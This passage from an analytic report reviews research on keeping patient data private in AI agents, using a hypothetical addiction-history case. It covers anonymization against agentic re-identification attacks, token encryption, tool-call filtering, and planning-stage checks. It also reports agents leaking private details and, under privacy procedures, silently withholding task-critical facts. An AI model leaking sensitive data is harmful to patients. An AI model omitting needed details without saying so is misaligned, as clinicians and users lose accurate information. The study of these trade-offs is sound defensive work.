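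The surgeon's note also lacks one of Part 2's main protections. Nobody may use the programme's records against Keller in a criminal, civil or administrative case without Keller's consent or a court order, and that ban also applies to anyone who receives the records. It doesn't cover what the surgeon writes down from a conversation, so a patient who knows the rule has a reason to say nothing.

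## Tests of designs that limit both exposure and missing information

A hospital has options between showing its agent the whole chart and deleting "heroin detox" without a trace. It can change what the model reads, what the model sends to its tools, or how the agent plans. Researchers have tested designs of all three kinds, which differ most in who is trusted with the original text.

### Before the model: masking a text and restoring safe detail

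Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, built a system called AURA for organisations that want to publish interviews. It works in four stages:

1. A language model with web search lists details that could identify the speaker. It starts with eight standard attributes, such as age and occupation, and adds any that are peculiar to this interview.
2. A model rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer those attributes or reaches a limit. Every passage that changed becomes a mask.
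3. A model writes several sets of replacements for the masked passages and leaves the rest of the original alone.
4. One model tries to infer the attributes from each version, and another scores how much useful content the version lost. The system puts privacy first and uses lost content to break ties.

The test used 53 of Anthropic's interviews for which an agent had already narrowed the possible speakers to one person or a small group. Three attacking models then searched for the speakers again. The test measured usefulness by having another model try to recover pairs of facts, one about the speaker and one about what they said.

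| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Fact pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, which masks names and similar items | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier anonymizer based on a language model | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard attributes | 3–14 | 72.7–74.7% |
| AURA, with details specific to each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
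| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

Most of AURA's privacy gain comes from looking for details specific to each interview. Restoring detail after masking seems to make the text more useful. With the same model and the same eight attributes, AURA kept 72.7% of fact pairs and the earlier anonymizer kept 66.3%, though given the margin of error, the difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 points.

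In that eight-attribute version, AURA kept 95.1% of the facts about what people said but only 75.3% of the facts about who they were. A researcher studying attitudes to AI can accept that loss, but a medical agent needs facts such as Ruth Keller's age, which affects the dose. AURA's replacements also read like ordinary text, so an agent couldn't tell which details had changed.

AURA lets the anonymizing models read everything. A hospital could run the rewriting on its own computers, since two open-weight Qwen models did about as well as GPT-4.1. But the Qwen versions relied on a separate model with web search to find risky details, and searching the web for details of Keller's case could send those details outside the hospital.

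### Before the model: encrypting selected words

A hospital may instead want to hide sensitive words from the company that runs the model. *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (Sheth, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this called HERALD. It runs on the hospital's own computer and replaces each identifier, medical term, and other important noun or number with a coded string. The same word always gets the same string, so repeated mentions still match, as they do with consistent pseudonyms. If the encryption is reversible, the hospital can decode the strings with a key that the company never receives.

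A model trained on such text can learn something about how each string is used, much as a reader can work out from context that an unfamiliar word names a drug. The table shows the best results for one medical model, Llama-3-Med42-8B, on four-option multiple-choice exam questions.

| What the model read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original question and options | 76.51% |
| Selected words encoded in the question | 68.25% |
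| Selected words encoded in the question and options | 57.65% |
| Whole question encoded, options readable | 53.76% |

Selective encoding preserved much more accuracy than encoding everything, but it still raised the error rate from about 23% to 32%. Sheth and colleagues say HERALD is compatible with models that a hospital can reach only through a vendor's service, but their tests used models they had trained on the encoded text, none larger than 8 billion parameters. A model without that training would have little basis for interpreting the encoded strings, and a hospital that changed its key would presumably have to retrain the model.

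The text that HERALD leaves readable can also reveal what it encodes. If it encodes "HIV" in "The patient's HIV test came back positive", the rest of the sentence still narrows down the diagnosis. Someone with many notes could also study which encoded strings appear together to infer what they mean. This weakness is hard to separate from the design's benefit, because the model does better by learning what the strings imply, and whoever hosts the model could learn the same thing.

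HERALD hides clinical facts from the host by hiding them from the agent too. In the case of Keller's agent, it would probably encode "67", "heroin" and the dates. The agent might learn that one string often appears near mentions of addiction treatment, but it couldn't calculate that three weeks had passed since the detox.

### Between the model and its tools

A filter can also act after the agent has read the chart, limiting what the agent passes to other companies' software. This way, the agent has the facts it needs.

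Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, give the example of a user who asks about the weather near an oncologist's office. The agent sends the weather service the name and street address of a cancer hospital, although the city would have been enough. In their tests, three models from 2024 included unnecessary private data in 81–88% of tool calls. When instructed to minimize such data, the models still included it in 36–76% of calls.

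ToolMinimize intercepts each call and deletes private details, makes them broader, shortens them or substitutes artificial values. It measures exposure by adding up a cost for every private item:

- privacy cost = sum of (sensitivity × exposure × lack of need)

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. Lack of need is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't. In the weather example, the hospital's name scores 4, the street address 3 and the ZIP code 3, totaling 10. Replacing them all with "New York, NY" lowers the total to 0.

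On 307 calls written by the three models, ToolMinimize cut the measured exposure of private data by 81.2–92.0%. Li and Xu also report 100% task validity, but that measure checks only whether the rewritten calls had the right format and kept the fields marked as necessary. When they ran 20 scenarios against simulated tools, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests from which ToolMinimize had removed the address. The reduction in exposure counts only private data that the software detected, and its basic version found only 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

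A tool's documentation often doesn't state which data the tool needs. In those cases, ToolMinimize treats required fields as necessary and deletes private data from optional ones. Suppose a drug interaction checker has an optional field for current medicines. ToolMinimize could delete buprenorphine from the request, and the checker, lacking that information, would report no interaction. The agent might trust this false result even though it had read about the drug.

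*ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) adds the option of asking the user. Its software checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it and whether this recipient should have it. It then applies fixed rules to keep the value, hide it or hold it until the user approves, and logs every decision. For example, a hotel gets the travel dates the user typed, but gets a phone number from the user's stored profile only if the user approves.

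Fu and Fu tested ArguShield with four models on 120 tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. They measured how often agents disclosed a value that the software should have hidden or asked the user about. ArguShield reduced this rate from 0.84 to 0.09 on standard tasks and from 0.76 to 0.06 on high-risk ones. Agents using it completed 97% of tasks when the user approved every request. A plain privacy instruction prevented slightly more disclosure, but agents then completed only about 75% of standard tasks and 69% of high-risk ones.

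ArguShield's remaining mistakes were mostly cautious. It withheld too much in 43% of them, asked the user unnecessarily in 39%, and released too much in 18%. Agents completed about 93% of tasks even when the simulated user rejected every request, so few tasks depended on the values that needed approval. Filtering is harder for a medication plan, which can depend on the details that a privacy rule would withhold.

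### Whether agents can use private details without revealing them

*TRAP* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested both how often models complete tasks and how often they reveal private details. Each of its 500 cases pairs a task that requires a private detail with a separate question asking for it, such as "What is the passport number?" Of the 22 models tested, all that completed more than 60% of the tasks also revealed the detail more than 73% of the time. GPT-5 completed 72.2% of the tasks and revealed 87.2% of the details.

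These results make the models look worse than they are. The basic prompt contained no instruction to keep anything private, and the benchmark counts every disclosure as a leak, even one to an authorized user. Moon and colleagues justify this on the grounds that an agent can't verify who is using it. But a doctor who asks for Keller's age should normally get an answer, and a hospital can check the doctor's identity outside the model.

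Adding privacy instructions reduced disclosure but lowered task accuracy. No prompt did well on both, not even those that software had optimised for the purpose.

Moon and colleagues argue that prompts and training can never fully solve this problem. The last step in a language model, called softmax, turns the model's scores into probabilities and gives every possible token a probability above zero. Suppose an attack has N positions, and each has at least a probability ε of triggering a leak, whatever came before. Then:

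- P(leak) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ ≥ 1 − e^(−εN)

As N grows, the right-hand side approaches 1. The proof assumes that a fixed ε above zero exists and that any model able to complete the task must have a leak trigger somewhere in the attack.

The algebra is correct, but ε could be tiny. If ε is one in a trillion, the formula guarantees only about a one-in-a-million chance of a leak from an attack with a million positions. Hiding the passport number from the model wouldn't bring the probability to zero either, because softmax would still give the right number some probability as a guess.

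The assumption about task completion is nearly the same as the conclusion. The proof treats a trigger as a leak, so if every successful model has a trigger, every successful model leaks, regardless of the attack's length. The paper's justification for the assumption shows only that a leak is possible.

The theorem also doesn't explain the test results. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero where they could. At that setting, a model always picks its most likely token, so very unlikely tokens never appear. The models revealed passport numbers because answering the question was their most likely response, and better training might change that. The experiments show a trade-off for these models and prompts, but the theorem doesn't show that a large one must persist.

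Moon and colleagues recommend a design that has merit even without the theorem. It replaces each private value with a labelled key, such as [PRIVATE_buyer_ein] for a buyer's tax number. The agent passes the key to a tool, and software outside the model swaps in the real value. With precise masking, every model tested avoided disclosure at least 90% of the time and kept about the same task accuracy. Both measures fell when software had to locate the private parts of an image itself.

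Labelled keys work when the agent only has to carry a value from one place to another, as with Keller's record number or home address. An agent can't choose a dose if all it sees is [PRIVATE_age]. A dosing tool could look up the age and return a dose, but the tool would then be making that part of the decision. The label can also give away the secret, as [PRIVATE_detox_date] would.

### During planning

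*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read everything and makes it reason about disclosure before it acts. The agent rates how sensitive each item is, then drafts a plan that lists where the item came from and who would receive it. It also considers what each recipient could infer by combining the new information with what they already know. For instance, a hospital's debt collector could check a vague phrase like "medical hardship" against clinical records. The agent then carries out the plan, revises it, blocks it or asks the user.

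The researchers tested PrivacyFlow on 986 sequences of four to eight office tasks involving email, calendars and notes. A single leak made the whole sequence fail on privacy. The table shows results without and with PrivacyFlow. The task score, from 0 to 1, is a judge model's rating of how well the agent did what the user wanted.

| Model | Sequences without a leak | Task score | Tasks on which it consulted the user |
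|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% → 81.7% | 0.85 → 0.76 | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% → 75.1% | 0.97 → 0.94 | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% → 68.8% | 0.96 → 0.91 | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% → 75.3% | 0.92 → 0.77 | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% → 58.8% | 0.89 → 0.78 | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% → 69.8% | 0.90 → 0.72 | 63.4% |

A simple privacy instruction, tested on three of the models, changed the share of individual tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and lowered it for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The full procedure was much more effective, but it took that model about 3.9 times as long.

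To find out why leaks remained, Staab and colleagues classified 200 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures with PrivacyFlow. The most common type was flawed minimization (101 cases), in which the agent planned to share more revealing content than the task required. In one example, it gave a full street address to someone who needed only to confirm a ZIP code. In another 62 cases, the agent misjudged how sensitive something was or what a person had consented to.

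The same model also withheld too much. It failed 240 tasks with PrivacyFlow that it had completed without PrivacyFlow, and in 201 of those, neither attempt leaked anything. In 95 of the 201, the agent acted but left out details critical to the task. In a letter to Keller's family doctor, for example, it could leave out Keller's loss of opioid tolerance.

PrivacyFlow generally omits an item when a masked field would reveal something. This protects the secret, but the recipient isn't told that anything is missing.

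### A combined design for Keller's discharge plan

A hospital could combine several of these ideas. It would start by letting the agent see Keller's age, which Safe Harbor doesn't require it to remove. If it still wanted to hide the addiction, the discharge plan could go through five steps:

1. **Marker:** Every chart carries the line "substance use history withheld", whether or not the patient has such a history. The agent therefore treats the history as unknown.
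2. **Safety flag:** A pharmacist or a program with access to the full chart adds a constraint without the reason: "Opioid tolerance may be low. Do not use a standard starting dose."
3. **Question:** The agent drafts a cautious plan and asks the surgeon whether Keller should have an opioid at all. The surgeon can answer "use the alternative" without explaining why.
4. **Override:** If the surgeon doesn't know, the surgeon can open the hidden history and give a reason, which the system logs. The agent can't use the override, and the history appears only on the surgeon's screen.
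5. **Outgoing check:** Before the order reaches the pharmacy, software confirms that it contains the drug, the dose and the constraint, and nothing about the detox programme.

| Step | Tests on agents | Clinical practice |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | Partly tested, with notices about failed searches and the labelled keys of Moon and colleagues | Not the source of this step |
| Safety flag | None in the agent studies described here | Borrowed from drug allergy alerts |
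| Question | Tested with simulated colleagues and clinicians | Already routine between staff |
| Override | None; Fu and Fu tested a decision log but no override | Borrowed from "break the glass" |
| Outgoing check | Tested by Li and Xu, by Fu and Fu, and in the GapLeak check before submission | Not the source of this step |

None of these studies tested the five steps together, and the steps could interfere with one another. An outgoing check might delete the tolerance warning as unnecessary health data. A pharmacist who then saw an unusually low dose with no explanation might increase it.

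The safety flag is the least tested step, but in theory it can replace the history. In the invented prescribing example, the agent needs the history only to choose between two drugs. A flag that caught every history would reduce the expected loss to 0.1 per patient, the same as showing the agent the history. If the flag missed one history in ten, the loss would be 0.59, still below the 1.09 from asking the doctor about everyone. The flag also needs a separate value for "not checked", or the agent could mistake an unfinished review for an all-clear.

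### Objections to the combined design

Like a marker, a flag reveals an addiction history if only patients with that history have it. The hospital can make the flag less revealing by also using it for other risks, such as old age, sleep apnoea or kidney disease. Suppose 15% of patients without an addiction history also have the flag. Then the probability that a flagged patient has a history of addiction is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95), or about 26%. This is much lower than the 100% for a flag used only for addiction, but still about five times the 5% rate among all patients.

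This cover adds no loss if the other patients need the same caution. If they could safely have taken the opioid, giving them the weaker drug adds 0.285 to the average loss per patient. Keller's age would justify a low starting dose anyway, so in this case the flag needn't imply heroin use.

Staff may press the override button out of habit if it is the quickest way past a delay. In the Indianapolis clinic, most presses were for patients with nothing hidden. A log deters misuse only if someone reviews it and can tell a good reason from a stock phrase.

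People may also approve requests without reading them. With PrivacyFlow, GPT-5.4 consulted a simulated user on 5,253 of 5,873 tasks, and that user accepted most plans. When the researchers counted every approved request as a success, the share of GPT-5.4's sequences with no leak and a task score of at least 0.5 rose from 69.9% to 98.2%. A real doctor who got that many requests might soon approve them all by reflex, which would not lower the score.

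ArguShield's tests have the same limitation, because their main disclosure rate excludes anything the user approves. Asking for approval less often might help. Fu and Fu found that when the simulated user approved at most the first request, approved values fell by about 41% and agents completed just as many tasks. In Keller's case, the surgeon would have to think harder to answer an open question, such as "What pain relief is safe for this patient?", than to press a button marked "approve".

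Output checks don't protect the chart from the company that runs the model. By the time ToolMinimize or ArguShield inspects a tool call, the model has already read the private data, and its host may have stored it. Li and Xu exclude malicious model providers from their threat model. In the combined design, only the marker and the flag hide the addiction from the host, and an answer such as "Keller used heroin until March" would reveal it.

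A hospital that wants its agent to read the full chart could run the model on its own computers or rely on a contract with the company that hosts it. If the hospital hides a patient's addiction history instead, buprenorphine on the medication list could still reveal the addiction to both the agent and the host.
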